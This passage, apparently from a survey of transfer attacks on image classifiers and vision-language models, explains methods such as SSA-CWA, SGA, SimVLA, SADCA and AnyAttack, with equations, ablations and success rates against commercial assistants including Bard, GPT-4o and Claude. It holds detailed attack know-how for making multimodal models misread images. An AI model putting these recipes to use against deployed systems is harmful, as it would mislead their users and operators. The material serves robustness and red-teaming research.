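The first term is the ordinary ensemble step, and the second moves the image to where the two gradients are more closely aligned. With the scaling, the method increases their cosine similarity.

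Chen and colleagues tested this on 31 classifiers and defences, using six surrogates, of which four were ordinary ResNets and two had been trained on adversarial images to resist them. The common-weakness attack raised success on leading defences by about 30 points over momentum alone. With the spectrum transformation added, success exceeded 99% on most undefended classifiers. The gradient-alignment part of the method helped most when the victim resembled one of the surrogates. It added nearly 30 points on a standard vision transformer, probably because one surrogate was also a transformer.

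Wang and colleagues found the opposite with four ordinary convolutional surrogates. On the nine models and defences outside that set, the common-weakness attack averaged 43%, against 52% for plain averaging. On the four vision transformers among them, the averages were 40% and 54%. The surrogates included no transformers or adversarially trained models, which may explain the reversal. The method seems to need a varied ensemble, and without one it can do worse than plain averaging.

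The benchmark supports flatness in general more than it supports this method. The two best attacks that change only how the gradient is computed, MEF and PGN, seek flat regions and average 76% and 68% on the twelve models other than ResNet-50. But RAP and GNP, which have a similar aim, average only 50% and 39%, so how an attack searches for flatness also matters.

### SSA-CWA on Bard

Dong and colleagues used SSA-CWA to push a picture's embedding away from the original on three encoders at once:

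$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}\lVert f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The encoders came from CLIP, BLIP-2 and a vision transformer. The attack was untargeted and ran for 500 steps at a budget of 16 on 100 pictures from the 2017 contest. The 22% success rate on Bard, from September 2023, counts pictures whose main object Bard misidentified, but not those where it was wrong only about colour, number or background. Bard refused to describe another 5%. Of the unaltered pictures, it misidentified none and refused to describe 1%. Dong and colleagues attribute some of the refusals to Bard's filters, which blocked pictures of faces and violent or sexual images and sometimes mistook an altered picture for one of these.

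The same pictures succeeded on 26% of trials with Bing Chat, which refused another 30%, and on 86% with Baidu's ERNIE Bot. They succeeded on 45% with GPT-4V, which OpenAI released the following month, partly because GPT-4V gave vague descriptions where Bing Chat refused. Images that fooled Bard with one wording of the request for a description also fooled it with others. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

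The number of steps may have mattered as much as the method. Chen and colleagues had tried SSA-CWA on Bard with the same three encoders and budget, but with only ten steps. Bard misdescribed 12% of the pictures, and the attack caused what they call "blindness" in another 27%. The 12% is not fully comparable to the 22% that Dong and colleagues reported, because they had no separate category for blindness and the two teams may have tested different versions of Bard.

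### Gains on vision-language models

The same Bard experiment by Chen and colleagues directly tests the common-weakness method, because they ran the spectrum transformation both with and without it. At a budget of 32, adding the method raised misdescriptions from 20% to 28%, blindness from 36% to 38% and refusals from 1% to 4%. At a budget of 16, blindness rose from 16% to 27%. With 100 pictures, a rise of 8 points could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the combined attack, since the common-weakness method needs about twice as much computation for the same number of steps.

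There is less evidence on individual transformations. When Li and colleagues replaced the random crops in M-Attack with other transformations, rotation and translation worked fairly well and colour changes much less so. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compares scaling and rotation in SimVLA, an attack on vision-language pretraining models that alters both pictures and captions. The two gave success rates within two points of each other at the stage that identifies which caption words to change, but the comparison has no untransformed version, so it does not measure how much either one helps. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) uses local shuffling to attack the same kind of model. None of these experiments runs SSA-CWA without its spectrum transformation, so that transformation's contribution remains unknown from this evidence.

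SSA-CWA does poorly as a targeted attack. At a budget of 16, Li and colleagues measured 9% success on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 and 4% on Gemini 2.0. Zhao and colleagues measured 10–26% on six commercial models from late 2026, with the highest rate on Grok 4.7. At a budget of 8, they tested five of those models and measured 2–7%. Four step sizes all gave 8–12% on GPT-6 Astra, so a badly chosen step size does not explain the weak results.

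SSA-CWA's success rate was 45% on GPT-4V and 9% on GPT-4o, but only the second test was targeted, so the drop does not show that OpenAI's models became more robust. A vague answer can count as a success in an untargeted test but not in a targeted one, and SSA-CWA often produces vague answers. Li and colleagues found vague descriptions in 21% of its failed targeted attacks on GPT-4o, 29% on Claude 3.5 and 75% on Gemini 2.0.

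### Cost

Zhao and colleagues measured 546 seconds per image for SSA-CWA and 22 for M-Attack on one RTX 4090 graphics card. According to Chen and colleagues, the common-weakness method takes only twice the computation of plain momentum, so most of the 25-fold difference probably comes from computing gradients on many spectrum-transformed copies of the image.

Despite the extra time, SSA-CWA succeeded less often than M-Attack. It succeeded on 11% of pictures against GPT-6 Astra and 17% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, while M-Attack succeeded on 40% and 85%. SSA-CWA also alters the picture more within the same limit. Li and colleagues measured an average change per pixel value of about 15 out of a permitted 16, compared with about 8 for M-Attack. Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out the most altered-looking pictures, and participants chose 54% of those made with SSA-CWA and 30% of those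 made with M-Attack.

These figures show that an attacker can get better results with much less computation. Li and colleagues found that M-Attack still beat SSA-CWA when they cut M-Attack from 300 steps to 100, which would take about 7 seconds per image at the measured speed. But the figures compare whole methods that use different surrogates, and M-Attack's crops are themselves random transformations, so spectrum noise or flatness might still help in a better attack.

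## Many captions and image scales as guidance, from SGA to SimVLA

Besides applying random transformations to the picture while computing the perturbation, an attacker can vary the text that the picture should stop matching. Attacks on vision-language pretraining models do this, and most of them change a word in each caption as well as the pixels. They are usually tested on retrieval, where the success rate combines the effects of both changes. At small pixel budgets, changing the caption often accounts for most of the success.

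### Altering the caption as well

Most of these experiments use the same four models. ALBEF and TCL share an architecture but have different training objectives. Both compare picture and caption embeddings to make a shortlist, then rank it with another network that processes pictures and captions together. CLIP ranks by its embeddings alone. Researchers use two versions, CLIP-ViT with a vision transformer and CLIP-CNN with the convolutional network ResNet-101. The usual limits are a pixel budget of 2 and one replaced word per caption.

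BERT-Attack, an earlier method for attacking text, replaces one word in the caption. It masks each word in turn to find the one whose absence changes the caption's embedding most. It then uses the language model BERT to generate substitutes, typically ten, and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) introduced Co-Attack, which combines attacks on the text and the image. According to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024), Co-Attack on CLIP first alters the caption, then pushes the image's embedding away from those of the altered caption and the original image. It measures distance with KL divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ. Coordinating the two changes matters because independent changes could move both embeddings the same way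 and leave them as similar as before.

### SGA's three stages

Co-Attack transfers poorly. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial images and captions made with Co-Attack on ALBEF succeeded 77.2% of the time on ALBEF but only 15.2% on TCL, which has the same architecture. These rates, and those below unless another test is named, are for text retrieval at rank 1 on Flickr30k photographs.

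Lu and colleagues traced many of the failures to captions the attack had not used. Each Flickr30k photograph has five captions, and Co-Attack uses one at a time. A picture pushed away from "a dog catches a frisbee" may still lie close to "a pet plays in the park", and a small difference between two models can be enough for the second model to match them. On ALBEF, 80.6% of Co-Attack's pictures matched none of their captions. On TCL, half of those pictures matched one of the unused captions.

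The Set-level Guidance Attack, or SGA, uses all the captions and several sizes of the picture. With $f$ as the surrogate's image encoder and $g$ as its text encoder, it starts by altering each caption $t_m$ to make it unlike the original picture $x$:

$$t_m'=\arg\min_{t\in B(t_m)}\cos\big(f(x),g(t)\big)$$

Here $B(t_m)$ is the set of captions that differ from $t_m$ by at most one word. The attacker then alters the picture to make it unlike all the altered captions, at every scale $s$ in a set $S$:

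$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\big(f(R_s(x+\delta)),g(t_m')\big)$$

$R_s$ resizes the picture to between half and one and a half times its original size, in five steps, and the attack also adds a little noise. Five captions and five scales give 25 similarities to reduce at once. In the last stage, the attacker returns to the original captions and alters them again, this time against the finished picture:

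$$t_m''=\arg\min_{t\in B(t_m)}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t)\big)$$

SGA raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL to 45.4%. The share of pictures that matched an unused caption fell from 50.5% to 28.9% on TCL, but only from 40.8% to 34.7% on CLIP-ViT. In ablations from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, Lu and colleagues found that more scales and more captions each improved transfer, though captions beyond the first few added little.

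Older techniques could achieve part of the improvement on TCL. Adding momentum to Co-Attack raised its success rate on TCL from 15.2% to 25.4%, which closed about a third of the gap to SGA. Momentum did not help when the attacker altered the image and the caption separately.

### The caption's share of the success

Ren, Zhao and colleagues reran these attacks for *On Success and Simplicity*, the paper that presents SimVLA. They used 1,000 Flickr30k photographs with 5,000 captions, and counted only matches that the victim had ranked correctly before the attack. With ALBEF as the surrogate and a pixel budget of 2, the success rates were:

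| What the attacker alters | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 3.7% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Caption alone | 12.8% | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| Both, separately | 18.6% | 29.8% | 32.2% |
| Both, with Co-Attack | 18.7% | 29.6% | 32.4% |
| Both, with SGA | 45.8% | 32.4% | 35.1% |

On the two CLIP models, SGA scores about 3 points higher than changing the caption alone, while Co-Attack gives no measurable improvement. On TCL, changing the caption alone gives 12.8%, so most of SGA's 45.8% depends on the changed picture or on how the two changes work together. The picture-only row comes from a plain iterated attack, and SGA's pictures alone may do better.

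A perturbation of 2 steps per pixel therefore has much effect only when the surrogate and victim are closely related. A later ablation with a budget of 8 steps per pixel fits this pattern. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that when ALBEF attacked TCL, leaving out the image change weakened the attack more than leaving out the text change. On the CLIP models, the two changes mattered more equally.

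Changing a caption can also make an attack succeed when the model has made no mistake. The attacks limit how many words change, but the replacement need not be a synonym. If "dog" becomes "cat", the caption no longer describes the picture, and a model is right to rank it lower. Ren and colleagues tested a defence that knows which word the attacker changed and deletes it. SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT fell only from 32.4% to 27.9%, still far above the 8.3% for a plain image attack. This suggests that much of the benefit of changing the text comes from removing an informative word rather than from the replacement.

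When attacks made on ALBEF were transferred to CLIP-ViT, the success rate at the stricter rank 10 was only 0.6% for changing the picture alone, 6.2% for changing the caption alone and 8.6% for SGA. At rank 1 on MS-COCO, which has 25,000 captions to search instead of 5,000, changing the caption alone succeeded 53.2% of the time.

### Sampling between pictures, in DRA and SA-AET

DRA, from 2024, and SA-AET, from 2025, keep SGA's three stages and add variety along the path from the original picture to the finished one. SGA computes its gradients only at the current altered picture. The two later attacks also use points between the original picture, an earlier altered version and the current one. Such a point can be written as

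$$\tilde x=a\,x+b\,x_{k-1}+c\,x_k,\qquad a+b+c=1$$

with no weight below zero, so $\tilde x$ lies inside the triangle that the three pictures form. If a pixel has values of 120, 121 and 122 in the three pictures, equal weights give 121. Gradients from many such points depend less on the exact position the attack has reached on the surrogate. Both attacks also score each replacement word against all three pictures instead of one.

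SA-AET also changes how it measures similarity. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the attacker samples 40% of the captions in the dataset and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which their embeddings vary most. A matrix $P$ projects all embeddings onto those directions, and the attack reduces $\cos(f(x)P,\,g(t)P)$ instead of the ordinary similarity. This reduces the influence of directions that carry little meaning in captions and may be peculiar to the surrogate.

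In the tests by Ren and colleagues, DRA reached 48.2% on TCL and 36.7% on CLIP-ViT, which is 2 and 4 points higher than SGA. SA-AET reached 54.7% and 37.8%, which is 9 and 5 points higher than SGA. Both attacks are slower, taking 104 minutes (DRA) and 134 minutes (SA-AET) on the whole test set, compared with 54 for SGA.

### SimVLA

SimVLA changes each of SGA's stages, and two of the three changes concern the text. BERT-Attack chooses the word to replace by looking only at the caption, although the aim is to separate the caption from a particular picture. SimVLA chooses the word using the picture. It makes four copies of the photograph with random noise, averages their embeddings into a centre $c$, and compares $c$ with the caption after masking each word $w$ in turn:

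$$w^*=\arg\max_{w}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(c\,\Vert\,g(t\setminus w)\big)$$

The attacker replaces the word whose removal moves the caption furthest from the picture, and picks the substitute that makes the caption least similar to the same centre.

Before altering the picture, SimVLA removes the word least relevant to the picture from each altered caption. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a dog plays with a ball "under the guidance of owner", but the owner may be barely visible, so pushing the picture away from "owner" wastes part of the perturbation. Any two of the four surrogates ranked the same word as least relevant in 35–56% of cases, against 9% for random choice, so the rankings are at least partly shared between models.

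The final change is to delete the third stage. In SGA, this left pictures and captions more similar on the surrogate, with an average cosine of −0.083 instead of −0.093, which is worse by the attack's own objective. Yet the success rate rose from 32.4% to 35.7% on CLIP-ViT and from 35.1% to 42.8% on CLIP-CNN. A likely reason is that the third stage chooses words against a picture whose embedding has moved much further on the surrogate than on the victim. Words chosen against the untouched picture do not depend on that movement.

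Removing the third stage helps SGA and DRA on average but not SA-AET, although Ren and colleagues conclude that it helps all three older methods. Averaged across three victim models, both retrieval directions and ranks 1 and 10, SA-AET's success rate is 37.2% with the stage and 36.9% without it. SA-AET already scores its words against the original picture as well as the altered ones, which may be why it has less to gain.

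SimVLA also uses momentum with an optimiser that seeks flat optima, so Ren and colleagues removed each part separately:

| Version, with ALBEF as surrogate | TCL | CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Full SimVLA | 63.7% | 52.5% |
| Word chosen from the caption alone | 60.9% | 41.6% |
| Irrelevant word kept | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Third stage restored | 62.7% | 45.8% |
| Plain optimiser | 59.4% | 50.7% |

On CLIP-ViT, the choice of word accounts for 11 points, the deleted stage for 7, and dropping an irrelevant word for 1. SimVLA's success on dissimilar models therefore comes mainly from an improved text attack. On TCL, the optimiser matters most, though no single part accounts for more than about 4 points. The order of the stages also matters, since altering the image before the caption cut success on CLIP-ViT from 52.5% to 41.6%.

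### Larger pixel budgets

The advantage of a better text attack shrinks as the picture is allowed to change more. Ren and colleagues ran four attacks from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at three pixel budgets, with one replaced word throughout:

| Pixel budget | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA | SimVLA's lead over SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.4% | 36.7% | 37.8% | 52.5% | 14.7 points |
| 8 | 42.9% | 44.8% | 55.2% | 63.3% | 8.1 points |
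| 16 | 47.0% | 57.1% | 71.3% | 72.2% | 0.9 points |

When the budget rises from 2 to 16, SA-AET gains 33 points, SimVLA 20 and SGA 15. Sampling between pictures therefore helps only when the perturbation is large enough to move the victim's embedding, and at 16 it makes up for a weaker choice of words. A lead of 0.9 points on 1,000 photographs could be chance. Since most attacks on models that answer in text use a budget of 16, a ranking at 2 is a poor guide to which image technique would work best against those models.

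On CLIP-ViT, replacing a second word raises SimVLA's success rate more than quadrupling the pixel budget does. At a pixel budget of 2, success rises from 52.5% with one replaced word to 69.3% with two and 93.9% with five. With one word, halving the budget to 1 lowers success only to 47.6%, still 10 points above SA-AET at a budget of 2. The pixel budget matters much more on TCL, where success rises from 46.3% at a budget of 1 to 91.0% at 16.

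### Contrast with unrelated captions

Two papers from 2026 work at a budget of 8, where image techniques have more room. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, argue that earlier attacks only push a picture away from its own captions and give it nowhere to go. Their attack, SADCA, also pulls it towards captions of other pictures, $n_1,\dots,n_K$, chosen at random:

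$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_m')\big)-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(n_k)\big)$$

With $K=20$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the unrelated captions have a total weight of 4, compared with 5 for a picture's own captions. In each of five rounds, the attack chooses the replacement words again and then updates the picture in ten steps, using random crops, other image transformations and pairs of captions joined together.

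SADCA thus repeatedly chooses words against an altered picture, a step that SimVLA removes. Li and colleagues found that a version without the repeated exchange did worse. This need not conflict with SimVLA's result, because SADCA also scores each word against a version of the original picture brought closer to its captions, which should limit overfitting to the surrogate.

In transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SADCA succeeded on 81.1% of images, compared with 55.6% for SA-AET. At rank 10 the rates were 55.1% and 26.3%. But SA-AET ran for ten steps with few transformations. When Li and colleagues ran it for 50 steps and added SIA, an input transformation developed for attacks on classifiers, it reached 75.7%. A similar upgrade raised SGA from 36.7% to 49.8%. Most of that gain came from SIA, which raised the rate to 47.5% even with ten steps.

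In one ablation, Li and colleagues replaced SADCA's transformations with SIA, so that both attacks used the same one. SADCA then scored 70.6%, below SA-AET's 75.7%, but it stayed ahead with CLIP-CNN as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the victim, at 76.6% against 69.6%. The contrast with unrelated captions seems to help for some surrogates, but SADCA's large lead in the main comparison is due in good part to its crops and other transformations. SADCA is also faster, taking 4.4 hours for the whole test set against 11.1 for the upgraded SA-AET.

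### Subtracting the surrogate's own bias

Yu and colleagues tried to identify the part of a gradient that comes from the surrogate rather than the picture. They computed perturbations on inputs with almost no content, such as random noise or the average of all pictures in the dataset, and added them to real photographs. These perturbations still fooled the surrogate, CLIP-ViT. Relative to their success on CLIP-ViT, however, they transferred much worse to ALBEF and TCL than perturbations computed on the photographs themselves. The drop was smaller on CLIP-CNN, which is related to the surrogate.

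Their method, DeBias-Attack, optimises a second perturbation on the average picture with a little noise. At each step it computes two gradients on the real photograph, $g_m$ with the main perturbation and $g_r$ with the second one, and removes most of their overlap:

$$d=g_m-\beta\,\frac{\max(g_m^{\top}g_r,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For two pixels with $g_m=(3,4)$, $g_r=(1,0)$ and $\beta=0.9$, the overlap is 3 and the corrected direction $d$ is $(0.3,\,4)$. The correction nearly removes the first pixel's contribution because even a picture without content would have led the attack to change that pixel. The attack then adds $d$ to the gradient at the final picture and takes a sign step.

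For adversarial images made on ALBEF, the correction raised the success rate against CLIP-ViT from 56.9% to 70.1%. Against TCL, the rate fell from 93.3% to 91.9%, as one might expect if related models share a bias. The 13-point gain on CLIP-ViT probably overstates the benefit, because the ablation chose the correction strength of 0.9 by its results on the victim models. The success rate was 66.5% at a strength of 0.8 and 63.9% at 1.0, so a gain of about 7 to 10 points is a safer estimate.

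Yu and colleagues also derive that, to first order, the correction helps if the victim's gradient points against $g_r$ and hurts if the two point the same way. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim cannot check this, so the method relies on the average picture exposing biases that the victim does not share.

All three 2026 papers tested SA-AET from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at a budget of 8 and found success rates of 55–56%, so their own results can be roughly compared. On the same test, SimVLA scored 63.3%, DeBias-Attack 70.1% and SADCA 81.1%. SADCA used 50 image steps, while the other two used 10 or fewer.

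### From retrieval to models that answer in text

Ren and colleagues showed their altered pictures and captions to vision-language models and asked whether each pair matched. The instructions told the model to overlook small differences and report a mismatch only if a main object or key attribute was absent or contradicted. Every reported mismatch counted as a success. The pairs came from ALBEF at a pixel budget of 2:

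| Victim model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 51.1% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.1% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 68.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 47.4% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 45.2% |

These rates do not show that the pictures fooled the models. If the replaced word changes the caption's meaning, "mismatch" is the right answer. There are no rates for untouched pairs, so LLaVA's rate of 90% or more on every attack may partly reflect a tendency to report mismatches.

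The ranking of the methods also suggests that the captions explain the differences. SGA beats DRA and SA-AET here, although it trails both in retrieval. DRA and SA-AET select words in similar ways, and their rates differ by less than 1 point on every model in the table. The same ranking appears in retrieval on TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist altered images, where SimVLA scores 64.6%, SGA 58.0%, DRA 53.7% and SA-AET 53.1%. The perturbation has little effect on such a model, so the differences between attacks should come mainly from the text. The results on the GPT models look similar.

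Li and colleagues ran a similar yes-or-no test for SADCA at a budget of 8 and included untouched pairs. GPT-5 rejected 23.9% of the untouched pairs, 60.3% of SA-AET's pairs and 78.6% of SADCA's. Claude 4.5 rejected 21.8%, 72.3% and 79.0%, and Gemini 2.0 rejected 7.0%, 38.5% and 52.1%. The higher rejection rates for attacked pairs show that the attacks change the answers. Isolating the effect of the altered pictures would require another test that pairs altered captions with untouched pictures.

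Image captioning avoids the problem because the victim receives only the picture. The CIDEr score measures how closely a generated caption agrees with captions written by people. BLIP, a later model by some of ALBEF's developers, scores 133.3 on untouched pictures. With adversarial pictures computed on ALBEF at a budget of 2, Lu and colleagues measured 125.5 for Co-Attack and 116.0 for SGA, so BLIP still described most pictures well. At a budget of 8, Li and colleagues measured 91.4 for SGA, 65.7 for SA-AET and 50.3 for SADCA. The methods rank in the same order as in retrieval in this test, which uses a close relative of the surrogate and a larger perturbation.

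The evidence is weaker for less closely related models. Yu and colleagues asked several models to describe the altered picture and used CLIP to score how well the description fitted. They counted an attack as successful if the score fell below the average for unaltered pictures, but roughly half of all unaltered pictures would also meet that criterion. SA-AET's success rates of 58.7% on GPT-4o and 52.7% on Claude 3.5 are therefore close to what we would expect with no attack. DeBias-Attack reached 67.5% and 67.7%. On BLIP-2, the two attacks scored only 3.7% and 10.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold set at the average.

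In a direct comparison of the two attacks, which does not depend on the threshold, DeBias-Attack produced the worse-fitting description for 62% of pictures on GPT-4o and 67% on Claude 3.5, leaving out ties. The difference in fit was small. On GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.330 for DeBias-Attack and 0.339 for the other attack. Better transfer in retrieval therefore had some extra effect on these models' descriptions, but far less than the 14-point gap between the two attacks on CLIP-ViT would suggest.

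## A network trained to produce perturbations, as in AnyAttack

The attacks described so far optimize a perturbation from scratch for each image, computing gradients at every step. An attacker can instead train a generator network to output perturbations. Training takes a long time, but each perturbation then needs only one forward pass and no gradients.

### Generators built against classifiers

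Early generators produced perturbations that fooled image classifiers. The generator in *NAG* (2017) turns ten random numbers into a 224×224-pixel perturbation, and different numbers give visibly different perturbations. One version learned to fool seven classifiers at once. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Poursaeed and colleagues (2018) kept the input noise fixed, so their generator produced a single perturbation to add to any image.

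By 2021, researchers were training generators for targeted attacks that transfer to unseen classifiers. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), Naseer, Khan and colleagues argued that older attacks transferred poorly because they relied on the boundaries between categories, which differ from one classifier to another. They trained a generator to make altered pictures, as a group, resemble pictures of the target category. When they computed the attack on one classifier and tried it on a stronger one, the stronger one chose the target category 32.6% of the time. The generator in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) takes a code for the target category as well as the picture, so one network can target many categories.

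Vision-language models can describe almost anything, so a fixed list of categories suits them poorly. AnyAttack replaces the category code with the embedding of a target image.

### How AnyAttack trains its generator

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, start with a CLIP encoder $f$ whose weights stay fixed. The encoder turns a target image $x_t$ into 512 numbers, and a generator $G$ turns those numbers into a perturbation the size of a picture. The attacker trims the perturbation to the budget, which is 16 in their experiments, and adds it to a source image $x$:

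$$x'=x+\Pi_\epsilon\big(G(f(x_t))\big)$$

The generator never receives the source image, so a given target always produces the same perturbation.

Training needs no labels or captions, because each picture's own embedding serves as the target. Zhang and colleagues compute a perturbation from each picture in a batch, shuffle the pictures, and add the perturbations to them in the new order. If the perturbation computed from a picture of a dog is added to a picture of a cake, the encoder should give the altered picture an embedding close to the dog's.

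Let $u_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$, and $v_i$ the embedding of the altered picture that carries picture $i$'s perturbation. The loss is CLIP's contrastive loss, with the altered pictures in place of the captions. It falls as $v_i$ moves towards $u_i$ and as the embeddings of the other altered pictures move away from $u_i$. One of those other pictures is usually picture $i$ itself with a different perturbation. In the example, the loss pushes the embedding of the dog photograph with the ship's perturbation away from the embedding of the original dog photograph. The loss thus trains the network to produce perturbations that add the content of the target and suppress the content of the picture underneath.

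Zhang and colleagues add each perturbation to five pictures, each assigned by a separate shuffle, because a small, fixed set of source images would lead the generator to overfit to that set. They also lower $\tau$, which sets how sharply the loss contrasts the pictures, from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps. An altered picture whose similarity to the target is 0.1 higher than another's gets 1.1 times the other's weight in the loss when $\tau$ is 1, and 4.2 times when $\tau$ is 0.07. Later training therefore concentrates on the pictures that are hardest to tell apart.

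Zhang and colleagues trained the network on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. They ran 520,000 steps on three A100 graphics cards, with 600 images per card at each step. This comes to about 936 million images, or a little more than two passes through the collection.

A second stage fine-tunes the generator for 20 passes over a smaller dataset such as MS-COCO. This stage adds two auxiliary surrogates to the loss alongside CLIP: a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and EVA, a larger model first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they differ from CLIP and from each other. The generator still takes only the CLIP embedding as input, so the auxiliary surrogates do not slow it down after training. The fine-tuning loss is contrastive in both directions for retrieval and cosine similarity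 for other tasks.

### What pretraining and the extra surrogates add

Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator on MS-COCO from random weights to test the value of pretraining. It did much worse at retrieval than the generator they had pretrained on LAION-400M and then fine-tuned. Web-scale pretraining helps, but the pretrained generator also had 520,000 more training steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more varied images and how much from longer training.

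Pretraining does not by itself put a generator ahead of attacks that optimise each image. The table compares AnyAttack, with and without the auxiliary surrogates, with the best per-image attack in the same tests:

| Test | Best per-image attack | AnyAttack, CLIP only | AnyAttack, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CLIP with 16-pixel patches | 20.9 | 26.2 | 35.9 |
| Retrieval, larger CLIP with 14-pixel patches | 15.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
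| Judging whether a picture supports a sentence | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| Captions from InstructBLIP | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| Captions from BLIP-2 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Captions from BLIP | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| Captions from MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

The retrieval rows give the success rate at which the victim model matches the altered picture with the target's captions, averaged over both directions (image to text and text to image) and ranks 1, 5 and 10. The caption rows give CIDEr scores against the target's captions.

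With CLIP as its only surrogate, AnyAttack leads slightly in retrieval and trails on every other task. Most of its final lead comes from the two auxiliary surrogates, which the per-image attacks did not use. The caption scores are also low. BLIP scored 13, compared with 133 on unmodified images, which means its captions seldom matched the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models on 100 target images, asking each model whether the target's description was highly, partially or not relevant to the altered picture. With both "highly" and "partially" counted as success, AnyAttack reached 31% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. The best per-image attack reached 5% and 28%, and the 10-point gap on GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. AttackVLM scored 0–2%, which suggests that these models rarely call an unrelated description relevant. Still, getting a model to call the target's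 description partially relevant is a much weaker result than getting it to describe the target.

Other teams' results for AnyAttack vary widely. On GPT-4o, with the judge's threshold at 0.3, Li and colleagues measured 42% and a later team measured 6%. The two teams used different pictures and may also have used different versions of the generator, pretrained or fine-tuned, which perform differently. Zhao and colleagues measured 19–49% on six commercial models from late 2026, but only 4–5% on three older models when the source images were chest X-rays or overhead photographs. M-Attack reached 31–96% on the same images. The unfamiliar subjects may not be the cause of AnyAttack's low results, because it did just as badly on the same three models with ordinary photographs after mild JPEG compression.

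### A visible pattern

Li and colleagues criticise AnyAttack for producing "template-like images with poor visual quality." This is a likely result of its design, because the generator never receives the source image. It therefore cannot place its changes where the picture's texture would hide them, and it adds the same pattern to every picture aimed at a given target.

AnyAttack also uses more of the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues found that it changed pixel values by about 14 on average, out of an allowed 16, compared with about 8 for M-Attack. This fits the test in which people picked out AnyAttack's images much more often than those of other methods. The victim models' answers sometimes reflect the damage too. When AnyAttack failed on Gemini 2.0, Li and colleagues found vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 76% of cases, compared with 13% on GPT-4o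 and Claude 3.5.

### One perturbation for any picture

A universal perturbation is one that works on any source image. AnyAttack's perturbations are universal by design, because they depend only on the target. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tested several attacks in this stricter setting. For each of 100 target images, they used 20 source images to compute perturbations and 30 new ones to test them, with success again meaning a similarity above 0.3:

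| Attack | GPT-4o, same pictures | GPT-4o, new pictures | Gemini 2.0, new pictures | Claude, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| M-Attack | 91.2% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack | 93.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Simple universal attack | 66.7% | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

AnyAttack performs equally on both sets of pictures, as its design implies, but its performance is poor. M-Attack and FOA-Attack fail almost completely on new pictures, because a perturbation optimised on one picture depends on that picture's pixels. In one example with a cat as the target, FOA-Attack's perturbation relied on shadows in the source picture and failed on a picture that lacked them.

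The obvious remedy is to optimise one perturbation over $N$ source images at once:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_j+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big)$$

The simple universal attack in the table applies this idea to FOA-Attack's objective. Lu and colleagues found three remaining problems. Each step draws a random source image and random crops of both it and the target, which makes the gradients very noisy. The attack is also optimized to match every part of the source image to the target, including parts that have nothing in common with it. With only 20 source images, the result depends heavily on the starting point.

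TarVRoM-Attack makes one change for each problem. It compares the source with four views of the target instead of one, using three random crops and a fourth centred on the region where the surrogate's attention is highest. Averaging over $m$ independent views divides this part of the gradient's variance by $m$.

The second change gives more weight to the parts of the source that already resemble the target. The attack groups similar patch tokens into clusters, finds each source cluster's highest cosine similarity $r$ to any target cluster, and computes a weight

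$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-\gamma)/\beta}}$$

If the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a cluster with similarity 0.5 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with similarity 0.2 gets 0.27.

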